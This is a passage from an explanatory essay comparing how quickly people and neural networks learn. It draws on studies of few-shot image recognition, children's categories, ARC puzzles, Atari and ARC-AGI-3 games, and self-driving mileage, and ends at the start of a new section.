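The machines were networks that had already trained on ImageNet. The researchers froze their parameters and let only a single layer on top learn from each trial:

New weights = old weights + β × x

Here x is the list of numbers the frozen network produces for the picture, and β depends on the feedback. The researchers combined layers from 19 network designs with seven ways of calculating β, which gave 2,408 models.

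Over the first five trials, people beat every model. By the last few trials, many models had matched or overtaken them. The most accurate model averaged 88% over all hundred trials, compared with 82% for people. But five of the 22 people who completed every pair did significantly better than that model, averaging 92%.

The choice of frozen network layer explained 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models matched human learning, while the choice of learning rule for the top layer explained less than 0.1%. This is good evidence that priors are important. But all seven rules had the same simple form, so the experiment can't show whether people have a better rule for learning from the first few pictures.

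Freezing most of the network may be a reasonable simplification. According to *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, training monkeys on new objects changed a high-level visual area only modestly, and much of the learning took place in downstream circuits.

In a second experiment, people saw one picture of each object before the test. They recognised the objects almost perfectly when the researchers moved them, rotated them in the picture plane or changed the background. The models that best matched people in the first experiment did worse than people when the researchers changed an object's size, blurred it, added noise or deleted some of its pixels. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that some of this human lead could come from how much people have seen and how varied it was.

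### What counts as a modi?

Priors can also explain why children beat a network at some categories and lose at others. Qiu and Leong taught six invented categories, such as "modi", to 24 children aged five to seven. Each category was defined by size, shape or pattern. For each one, the child saw six pairs of objects, each pair for six seconds. The experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs, and the child then picked out its members from 12 new objects. An 18-layer image network learned from pairs of the same kind.

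The table shows average scores when the pairs made the defining feature easy to spot.

| Defining feature | Children, one pair labelled | Network, one pair labelled | Children, six pairs labelled | Network, six pairs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |

Children tend to assume that a name goes with a shape, so they can learn a shape category from one label but can go wrong when the category depends on size. When the pairs also differed in distracting ways, children scored 48% on size categories even with all six labels, while the network scored 100%.

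The comparison was less equal than the matching pairs suggest. The network had two advantages. It went through its examples 200 times, and the researchers told it whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, whereas the children heard only "Look at these!" The scoring, however, may have helped the children. Their score was the share of the six true members they picked, so a child who picked every object would have scored 100%, while the network's score also covered non-members.

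### Rules with exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (November 2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues gave people and neural networks the same training, trial by trial. They asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. There were eight kinds of bug, because body pattern, antennae and wings each came in two versions. One feature gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two kinds were exceptions. Everyone had 240 trials with feedback. For each person, the researchers then trained a small network with no pretraining on the same bugs in the same order, adjusting it once after every trial.

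When rules and exceptions were mixed from the start, 44% of the people and 41% of the networks learned to follow both the rule and its exceptions. Both groups tended to learn the rule first, and for a while they got the exceptions wrong more often than if they had guessed. When the exceptions were introduced gradually, 65% of the people and 51% of the networks learned both.

The researchers had tuned the networks' learning rate, internal noise and frequency of random slips to fit the human learning curves, so the similar speed is partly a result of that tuning. They also gave each network the three features as three numbers, while people had to look at a picture and notice what varied. Still, a network that starts from small random weights can learn this task from a few hundred examples when it is given the features. Networks may therefore need most of their data on visual categories to find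 useful features rather than to learn the categories themselves.

A second experiment with 1,027 people showed that even a short earlier task can act as a prior. Some participants first practised a rule based on one feature, while others practised a rule that combined two. Introducing exceptions gradually raised the share who mastered the bug task by the end of training from 42% to 79% in the one-feature group, but only from 51% to 73% in the two-feature group. The networks showed the same pattern.

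### Puzzles with two to four examples

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how well people and machines learn a new rule from very few examples. A puzzle typically shows two to four pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by reflecting a shape or letting coloured squares fall until they land on something. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right, usually within two attempts. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

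These examples contain much more information than a single label. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours can hold up to 332 bits, whereas the feedback on one of Lee and DiCarlo's trials holds at most one bit. A single pair of grids can therefore rule out a very large number of candidate rules, and the hard part is thinking of the right one.

Human scores depend on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition, says that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 60.2% for the average person. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the final set contains only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The 100% human score often listed for ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes the group's combined results, and a typical person would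 score lower.

The leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, gives these scores for November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% |

In mid-2025 the best model on a similar list, ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best?*, scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.93 per puzzle, and another scored 4.9% at $7.55. The winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% on the private puzzles for 20 cents each. On 4 December 2026 the competition's organisers announced that four teams had passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen's system at 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

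Cost per puzzle measures computation, not sample efficiency, since every solver gets the same examples. But computation can help a solver make better use of those examples. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that has a language model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks the result and corrects mistakes. A program that fails to reproduce the example grids must be wrong, so a few examples can rule out many wrong programs.

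Critics reply that such systems are built for this one kind of puzzle. Poetiq acknowledged that its solver was specialised but said the broader system behind it was designed for general use. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen's score came from hidden puzzles, so memorised answers can't explain it. Engineers can still prepare a system for the format, whereas the people who tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had no training in it. The scores therefore show that machines can now learn a new rule from as few examples as people, but not that they needed as little preparation.

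### Do the puzzles favour people who can see?

Hu and colleagues point out that many of the rules involve reflection, symmetry and gravity, which people know from years of looking at the world. A language model usually receives the grid as a string of tokens. If a grid 30 squares wide is written out row by row, a square and the one directly below it are 30 places apart, whereas a person looking at the grid sees at once that they touch.

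To test how much this matters, the researchers treated each puzzle as a picture. They trained a network with 18 million parameters only on ARC material, with no web text or photographs. The training set contained 400 puzzles, plus about 1,000 extra examples for each that a program had generated. For every new puzzle, they then trained the network briefly on the two to four examples provided, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies.

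The researchers added visual priors one at a time. They gave the network each square's two-dimensional position, grouped neighbouring squares into patches, and moved and resized the grids during training so that position and size would matter less. Together, these changes raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 from about 27% to 54.5%. Combining it with a second type of network raised the score to 60.4%, level with the average person. Without any practice on other puzzles, the network still solved 26%.

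Mithil Vakde, by contrast, argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that solving the puzzles takes very few priors, because the training puzzles already contain every concept in the evaluation set. His small network, which also trained only on ARC puzzles, scored 44%. But even if a learner can pick up every concept from the training puzzles, Hu and colleagues' results show that it scores much higher with the same puzzles when it starts with assumptions about space. People have those assumptions before they see their first puzzle, so the average human score overstates how much they learn from the examples alone.

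Simple visual priors are not enough for the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Hu and colleagues' best system scored 11.1% on them, though it had trained only on ARC-AGI-1. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. The program searches for short rules using built-in detectors for basic patterns, and it costs $0.000035 per puzzle. The leading language models score over 90%, so extensive pretraining and further training evidently supply something that these small systems lack.

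Pretrained models now match skilled adults on these puzzles and come close to them at drawing from one example. Adults are most clearly ahead in the first five trials with an unfamiliar object, and in recognising it from one picture despite blur or noise. However, the networks they beat in those tests had been trained on ImageNet and could adjust only one layer. Lee and DiCarlo's experiment predates the models that lead on ARC, so it didn't test whether those models would also fall behind people in the first five trials.

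## Who learns a new video game faster, and why?

An ARC puzzle comes with examples, but video game players have to produce their own by pressing keys and seeing what happens, so they must also decide what to try. Games are useful for comparing people and machines because both can start the same unfamiliar task without instructions, and a computer can count every action. Researchers can also redraw the screen without changing the rules, to stop players from using particular things they already know.

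### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, had 127 people each play one of four Atari games that were new to them for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that the arrow keys and space bar worked. The researchers compared their results with published scores for a double deep Q-network, one of the strongest game-playing networks of the time, which had learned each game from scratch.

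People did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they passed the score that the network reached after 115 hours. In three of the four games they reached the level of a professional tester who had practised for two hours. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the score that the network reached after 920 hours.

The researchers picked Frostbite and Venture because people were known to do better at them, and the other two games because the network did better. They also made the beginners look better by plotting each person's best score so far, whereas the tester's score was an average. But these choices can't explain the difference between a few minutes and 115 hours.

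To find out why people learned so fast, the researchers gave new groups help with Frostbite, a game in which the player meets birds and fish among ice floes. People who started playing without help averaged 356 points in their first game. Those who first watched 86 seconds of video of someone else playing averaged 1,144, and those who first read the original manual, which the network did not have and could not have read, averaged 1,848. Without help, people needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points.

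Another group played with the animals blurred into blobs, and scored about the same as people who could recognise them. Tsividis and colleagues argue that knowing about real birds is little use, because a bird could be food or an attacker, but birds in Frostbite push the player. However, the water, ice and igloos were still recognisable, and first-game scores varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

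### Taking away what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, removed much more. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and angry pink creatures. They also made versions that looked different but had the same layout and shortest solution. For each version they recruited 120 new players online and asked them to finish quickly, without telling them the goal.

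| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures replace them (creatures look like coins, the door like an enemy) | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Background textures hide which surfaces players can stand on or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
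| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Ladders look normal but need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Meaning, objects, usable surfaces and similarity all hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

In a separate test of gravity, Dubey and colleagues turned the screen on its side so that things fell sideways, and the average time rose to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. The 20-minute version included neither change.

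The study ranks the priors by how long people took without them. The most important was the expectation that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike, then knowing what objects mean and which surfaces are usable. But the version that hid objects among decoys also hid their meaning, and the version that used mismatched platforms to remove similarity also hid which surfaces were usable. With that overlap subtracted, hiding objects added 3.4 minutes, similarity 2.9, usable surfaces 2.9 and meaning 2.5, so the four are closer in importance than the ranking suggests. Adding these delays to the original game's time gives 13.5 minutes, well short of the 20 that players took when all four were hidden together. Players can therefore probably use one cue to make up for the loss of another.

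Even 20 minutes may be too low an estimate, because the people who finished the hardest version were presumably more patient or more skilled than those who gave up. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay. Many players said they could solve this version only by memorising it.

These players still knew a lot, such as that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. They had also probably played other games, where there is usually a goal and moving up or right often means progress. Dubey and colleagues made one version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

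To check whether the new graphics were just harder to see, the researchers trained an artificial agent on versions of a smaller game, rewarding it for curiosity as well as for finishing. Hiding meaning, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to its performance. Removing similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional design has a similarity prior built in.

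The human advantage shrank without these priors but did not disappear. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs with normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the agent needed about 4 million for each version. The human lead fell from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The agents of 2018 could not solve the larger game, but people finished its hardest version in about 20 minutes, or about 60,000 inputs at 3,000 a minute.

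Priors can also mislead players. In a game with a visible princess and hidden rewards, all 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

It is unclear how much of this knowledge comes from evolution and how much from childhood. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The prior they rank as most useful is also the earliest to appear, so it is either innate or learned from very little experience.

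### Giving a machine a better start

Allowing for people's prior knowledge is difficult when the machine has none. In a master's thesis at MIT, *On sample efficiency in artifical and biological agents*, Prinster (2019) designed tasks that each required a different aspect of intelligence, and compared people and artificial agents only after both had been through an initial stage of learning. This measures how much additional experience each needs. It removes the advantage of knowing the particular task, but a short introduction cannot give an agent the equivalent of a childhood.

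In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built some of that knowledge into a program. It started with general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and used them to build a model of each new game. It learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people needed.

Readers of an online essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, disagreed about what this proves. One objected that the program's success is no evidence about deep learning, because the program was not a deep network. Another replied that it shows where the human advantage comes from. If a known learning method can match people once it has suitable priors, and people learn more slowly without theirs, then much of human speed comes from the priors rather than from a better learning method. This is a good argument about people, but it leaves open whether a network could acquire the same concepts from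 as little experience as a child. The network that learned about objects from a few months of head-camera video is evidence that suggests it could learn some of them.

### Practising inside a world model

Networks have also become much faster without any built-in concepts. The main advance is to learn a world model of the game and practise inside it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe an agent that works this way. One part of its network condenses the screen into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the points the action will earn. Before each move, the agent imagines where different actions would lead and spends most of its search on the promising ones. For a sequence of three imagined moves, it calculates:

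Value = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × V

Each r is the predicted reward for one move. V is the network's estimate of all the rewards that would follow, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent also re-evaluates recordings of its earlier play with its current model. A move that once seemed pointless may now look valuable because the agent has since learned what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn from the same real action many times. But errors in the world model accumulate from one imagined step to the next, so early in training the agent relies on the rewards it actually received.

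Researchers compare such agents on a set of 26 Atari games called Atari 100k. The agent may take 100,000 actions in each game and holds each one for four frames. At 60 frames a second, this comes to just under two hours of play, about as long as the professional tester practised. The original EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on average within this limit, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). It beat the human score on 14 games, and EfficientZero V2 did so on 15.

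The table groups the games by the newer agent's improvement over random play, as a percentage of the human's improvement. The percentages come from the scores that Wang and colleagues list.

| Agent's improvement relative to the human's | Games |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000% | Breakout, Demon Attack |
| 300% to 1,000% | Asterix, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Krull, Road Runner |
| 100% to 300% | Assault, Bank Heist, Gopher, James Bond, Kung Fu Master, Pong, Q*bert, Up N Down |
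| 25% to 100% | Battle Zone, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man |
| 1% to 25% | Alien, Amidar, Chopper Command, Seaquest |
| Under 1% | Freeway, Private Eye |

On average, EfficientZero V2 improved more than twice as much as the human, but a few very large wins raise that figure. The agent mostly wins games that reward quick reactions and give points often. It mostly loses games that require a long search before any points arrive, such as Private Eye, where it scored about 100 points and the human scored nearly 70,000. Curiosity rewards helped earlier agents in such games, but those agents had far more practice. Freeway is a partial exception because several other agents came close to the human score within the same practice limit, although EfficientZero V2 scored nothing.

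In Frostbite, the agent reached 1,136 points after two hours. The people in Tsividis and colleagues' experiment reached about 1,000 in five minutes, and those who had read the manual on average beat the agent's score in their first game.

A network with no childhood and only two hours of play can beat a person with similar practice at over half of these games. Early comparisons of minutes of human play with hundreds of hours of network play partly reflected the training methods of the time. The original double deep Q-network was not designed to learn from little play, because a computer can easily run more games.

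The Dreamer agents train on whole sequences of imagined play instead of searching before each move. DreamerV3, from 2023, improved about half as much as the human in a typical Atari 100k game. It was also the first agent to learn, without human demonstrations, to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes thousands of decisions.

Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds without playing Minecraft before its test. It learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised inside that model. It could predict the effects of actions almost as well when only 100 of those hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. But 2,500 hours is about five months of a person's waking life, and the people in the recordings had already done the exploring.

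### Do imagined games count?

Steven Byrnes, who argues that most of the brain learns from scratch, objects to leaving imagined play out of the count of a learner's experience. In the discussion below *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he considers a version of AlphaZero that needs only 100 real games to learn the rules and then simulates tens of millions more. He would find the small number of real games interesting, but would still consider the simulated games essential to understanding how the system learns. People can also rehearse in their heads, but Byrnes points out that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to what is in front of them, so he thinks human imagination takes the place of real experience instead of adding to it.

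Even an efficient agent generates many more imagined states than it takes real actions. When controlling a simulated body, EfficientZero V2 generates 32 imagined states before each action, or 3.2 million for every 100,000 real actions, not counting its reuse of old recordings.

One reader replied that people might also run simulations, mostly unconsciously and perhaps far faster than real time. The essay mentions that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays past experience, but Byrnes doesn't find rapid unconscious simulation on this scale plausible. Nobody has counted how many moves a person imagines while learning a game, so the reader's suggestion remains only a possibility.

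Whether imagined games count depends on the question. They can be left out when measuring how much contact with the world a learner needs, because a world model contains only the agent's built-in assumptions and what it has learned from real play. The agent can't learn a rule from imagined games if the real ones gave no evidence of it. By that measure, two hours is the right figure for EfficientZero V2. Imagined games should count when comparing how readily a network and a person draw conclusions from their data, because one learner may have to go over the same two hours of play far more often than the other. Repeated passes through a text matter in the BabyLM comparison for the same reason.

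### Games nobody has seen before

Modern language models have been trained on text about Atari games, so ARC Prize designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) around 135 new games, 110 of which are not public. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In Dubey and colleagues' terms, the designers removed most of the meaning but kept the objects. They left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and allowed objects, simple geometry, basic physics and characters that pursue goals.

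Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A machine's score for the level is:

Score = (human actions / machine's actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a machine can earn only a little extra for beating the baseline. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

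When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows how quickly this changed on one of the two private sets.

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, carrying over only its own notes | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its earlier reasoning | September 2026 | 99.9% |

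The last two rows differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model pass notes to itself from move to move. Its other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for the model, which also preserve its hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore objects to comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% in the standard harness. The objection is sound if the scores are meant to measure progress between models. But keeping the reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a human player doesn't forget every thought she didn't write down.

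ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

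The human baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to beat. But ARC Prize paid participants for their time plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had little reason to think hard before every move, and that makes the baseline easier to beat. A model isn't penalized for thinking longer, but Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, so long deliberation before each move doesn't seem to explain its lead.

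Like EfficientZero V2, Astra succeeds partly by building a world model, but Astra's is symbolic. Its notes describe objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand that it invents for each game. Schema, an earlier system described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), made this method explicit. It had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use the program to plan. Schema scored 99% on the 25 public games with two Claude models. The public games are easier, however, and whenever the first model scored below 80% on a game, a second model tried it and the system kept the better result. The human baseline did not include this extra attempt.

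A pretrained model can write down the rules after a few observations because it has already learned about walls, keys, enemies and programs. EfficientZero V2 has to learn what an object is from the same two hours of play. This gap resembles the one between people playing Dubey and colleagues' original game and people playing it without visual cues, except that the pretrained model's knowledge comes from trillions of tokens.

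Models may also have practised on similar games. The designers suspect that AI companies trained models on many puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without being given it. The designers made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones so that such practice would help less. Any such practice would add to the models' preparation, though the action counts would still be correct.

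Skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at these games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small model scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently easier for such models than working out what to try.

The games also suit a learner that reasons well from single observations. They are turn-based and their rules are deterministic, so one well-chosen action can settle a question about the rules. Skills that take physical repetition, such as timing a jump in Frostbite, don't affect the score.

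## Do people also learn recent skills such as driving and programming faster?

Evolution could have given people much of what helps them in a new video game, such as the expectation that objects are worth exploring. It could not have given them algebra or computer programming. In Patel's interview with Ilya Sutskever in November 2025, Sutskever used this difference to argue that people have more than a head start:

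1. Evolution may explain why people see and move so well, since both abilities are ancient.
2. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.
3. People still learn them quickly, and what they learn is robust.
4. So people probably have a better way of learning, and not only better priors.

Sutskever calls this an indication rather than a proof. He adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the human method hard to copy.

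Experience may explain more of human vision, and evolution less, than he thinks. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But BabyZWM, the network trained on head-camera video, learned some basic visual skills from a few weeks or months of a child's visual experience. His conclusion doesn't depend on vision, because he bases it on the recent skills.

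### Old circuits for new skills

Evolution has had no time to adapt people to programming, which has existed for about three generations. Even writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. At the generous rate of 600 bits per generation, selection could have added only 15 kilobytes to the genome in that time.

But a prior can help with a skill it didn't evolve for. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that people learn cultural skills by reusing brain circuits that evolved for similar tasks. They called this neuronal recycling, and their main example is reading. In people who can read, a small patch of the left visual cortex responds strongly to written words, and it lies in nearly the same place whether they read English or Chinese. In adults who never learned to read, the same patch responds to faces and objects.

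Recycled circuits also retain biases from their original use. The visual system treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps people recognise a cup from either side. Children learning to write therefore often confuse b with d, and have to unlearn this prior.

The evidence for mathematics is similar. Marie Amalric and Dehaene reported in 2016 that when professional mathematicians judged advanced statements, they used brain areas that also respond to simple numbers, and made little use of language areas. Programming fits this pattern less well, since Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2020 that reading code mainly engaged a network people use for many kinds of difficult problem. If programmers rely on a general problem-solving system, evolution still supplied it, but it looks more like the broad learning ability Sutskever has in mind than a specialised prior. Brain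 scans can't settle the matter, because they show which areas are active but don't measure how many fewer examples people need when they reuse an old circuit.

The skills have also changed to suit people. Early programmers wrote in numeric machine code. Later ones designed languages with English words such as "if" and "while", partly because people found machine code hard to learn. Teachers likewise drop explanations that confuse their pupils. Mathematics and programming are therefore a biased sample of recent skills, since skills that people can't learn don't become school subjects. Language models train on the same notations and textbooks, but these were refined to suit human learners.

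### How fast is fast?

People don't learn mathematics quickly by most standards. A student who has four hours of lessons a week for nine 36-week school years gets about 1,300 hours of teaching. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests of 15-year-olds, 31% of students in member countries fell short of the basic level, which covers tasks such as comparing the lengths of two routes, and 9% reached the top two levels. Jens Bennedsen and Michael Caspersen's 2019 survey of introductory university programming courses found an average failure rate of 28%, even though most of the students had chosen the subject.

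Sutskever illustrates human learning with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does very well after only 100 hours and is likely to have the better career. He compares today's models to the first student and says the second has "it", a quality he remembers in a fellow undergraduate. But a student that memorable was presumably unusual, and may already have spent years on mathematics and puzzles. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever had no detailed answer.

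Models also reach a higher level than most people. In the interview, Patel took it as obvious that they were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, but they needed far more practice to get there. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he remarks that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent developer would seem to have a strange learning disability. To compare sample efficiency, though, we would need to know how much training a model needs to match an average school-leaver, rather than to overtake nearly everyone.

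Sutskever's third premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version still holds. People reach a moderate level in these subjects with much less material than anyone has used to train a leading model.

### Twenty hours at the wheel

Both sides cite driving because it is a recent skill that depends on old abilities. Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and Sutskever says 10. Patel adds that even if we count the teenager's first 16 years, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

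We can check this by converting miles to hours. Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a human driver by October 2026 (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026). Tesla's customers had driven 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17 billion miles, with its driver-assistance software by November (新浪汽车 [Sina Auto], *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里*, 2026). Waymo also reports tens of billions of simulated miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026), and the table includes 20 billion of them.

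The table assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour. It counts the teenager's waking hours as 14 a day for 16 years, or about 80,000 in total.

| Driving counted | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 80,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's first 20 million road miles | 670,000 | 33,000 times | 8 times |
| Waymo's 300 million driverless miles | 10 million | 500,000 times | 125 times |
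| Tesla's 17 billion assisted miles | 570 million | 28 million times | 7,000 times |
| Waymo's simulated miles | 670 million | 33 million times | 8,000 times |

Counting the teenager's life makes every ratio 4,000 times smaller. Patel's range is about right for Tesla and for Waymo's simulations, but too high for Waymo's road miles. A different average speed would change the ratios a little. At 15 miles an hour, they would all double.

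The first row shows why a company's latest mileage total is a poor measure of how many miles its software needed to learn to drive. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, when its cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over. The hundreds of millions of miles since then came from cars that could already drive. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, and deciding whether to count them poses the same problem as deciding whether to count the games that Atari agents imagine.

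### What the miles measure

Most logged miles are uneventful, and companies select the recordings worth training on, so the training set may be much smaller than the log. But a Waymo car collects far more raw data in an hour than a person does by looking through the windscreen, because it has many cameras as well as radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Tesla's high total mileage has not put it far ahead in self-driving. Elon Musk had said that safe driving without supervision would take about 10 billion miles of data, and 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026) reports that Tesla passed that figure by May 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October the company was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year. Tesla's own robotaxis had covered 10 million miles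 by December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear how many of those were unsupervised.

Waymo runs a larger driverless service than Tesla but has logged about a fiftieth as many miles. Its cars have more kinds of sensors than Tesla's and carry detailed maps, which Waymo calls a "prior". A teenager driving in an unfamiliar town has no such map. The miles a company logs therefore depend heavily on its equipment and business, as well as on how its networks learn.

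Learner drivers and self-driving companies also aim for different levels of safety. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply that human drivers have an injury crash about once every 260,000 miles and Waymo's cars once every 1.5 million. A company needs many millions of miles just to measure a crash rate as low as Waymo's, regardless of how much its software learns from them. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, so 20 hours of practice, or about 600 miles, is enough to get a licence but not to drive as safely as an experienced adult.

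Networks can learn from much less data when the standard is lower. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small network to steer from camera images, using about 72 hours of recorded human driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered by itself about 98% of the time. The researchers counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving, so 98% means about one intervention every five minutes. They also left out lane changes and turns from one road to another, which a teenager has to learn. A network with no childhood thus learned part of the skill from a few times as much practice as a teenager gets, but it was far from ready to drive alone.

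### Could a network learn to drive after a childhood?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the remaining difference to the small size of the network a car's computer can hold. By the essay's estimate, the 16 gigabytes of memory in Tesla's current hardware can fit about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses. Larger networks usually need less data to reach the same accuracy, so a small network in a car might need many more miles than a large one would.

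This can't be the whole explanation. Waymo trains large "teacher" models outside the car and has smaller "student" models learn from them. The car's memory limits the size of the student but not of the teacher, which learns from the original recordings.

In his reply to the essay, Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's data, because the teenager also has life experience. But he says no known general learning algorithm could drive as well as a person even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

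That last step is doubtful. Even if the method worked, the result might be too large or slow for a car, and a company selling rides has little reason to limit itself to 30 hours of data. The essay's author also agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for building world models that transfer to new tasks. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari agent with a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

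Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is less than a quarter of the teenager's waking life but nearly 900 times her driving practice. So even if this optimistic guess is right, people need far less practice than a machine to add one more skill, unless the machine first gets a childhood of its own. Byrnes's test would show how much such a childhood helps.

### The cost of one more skill

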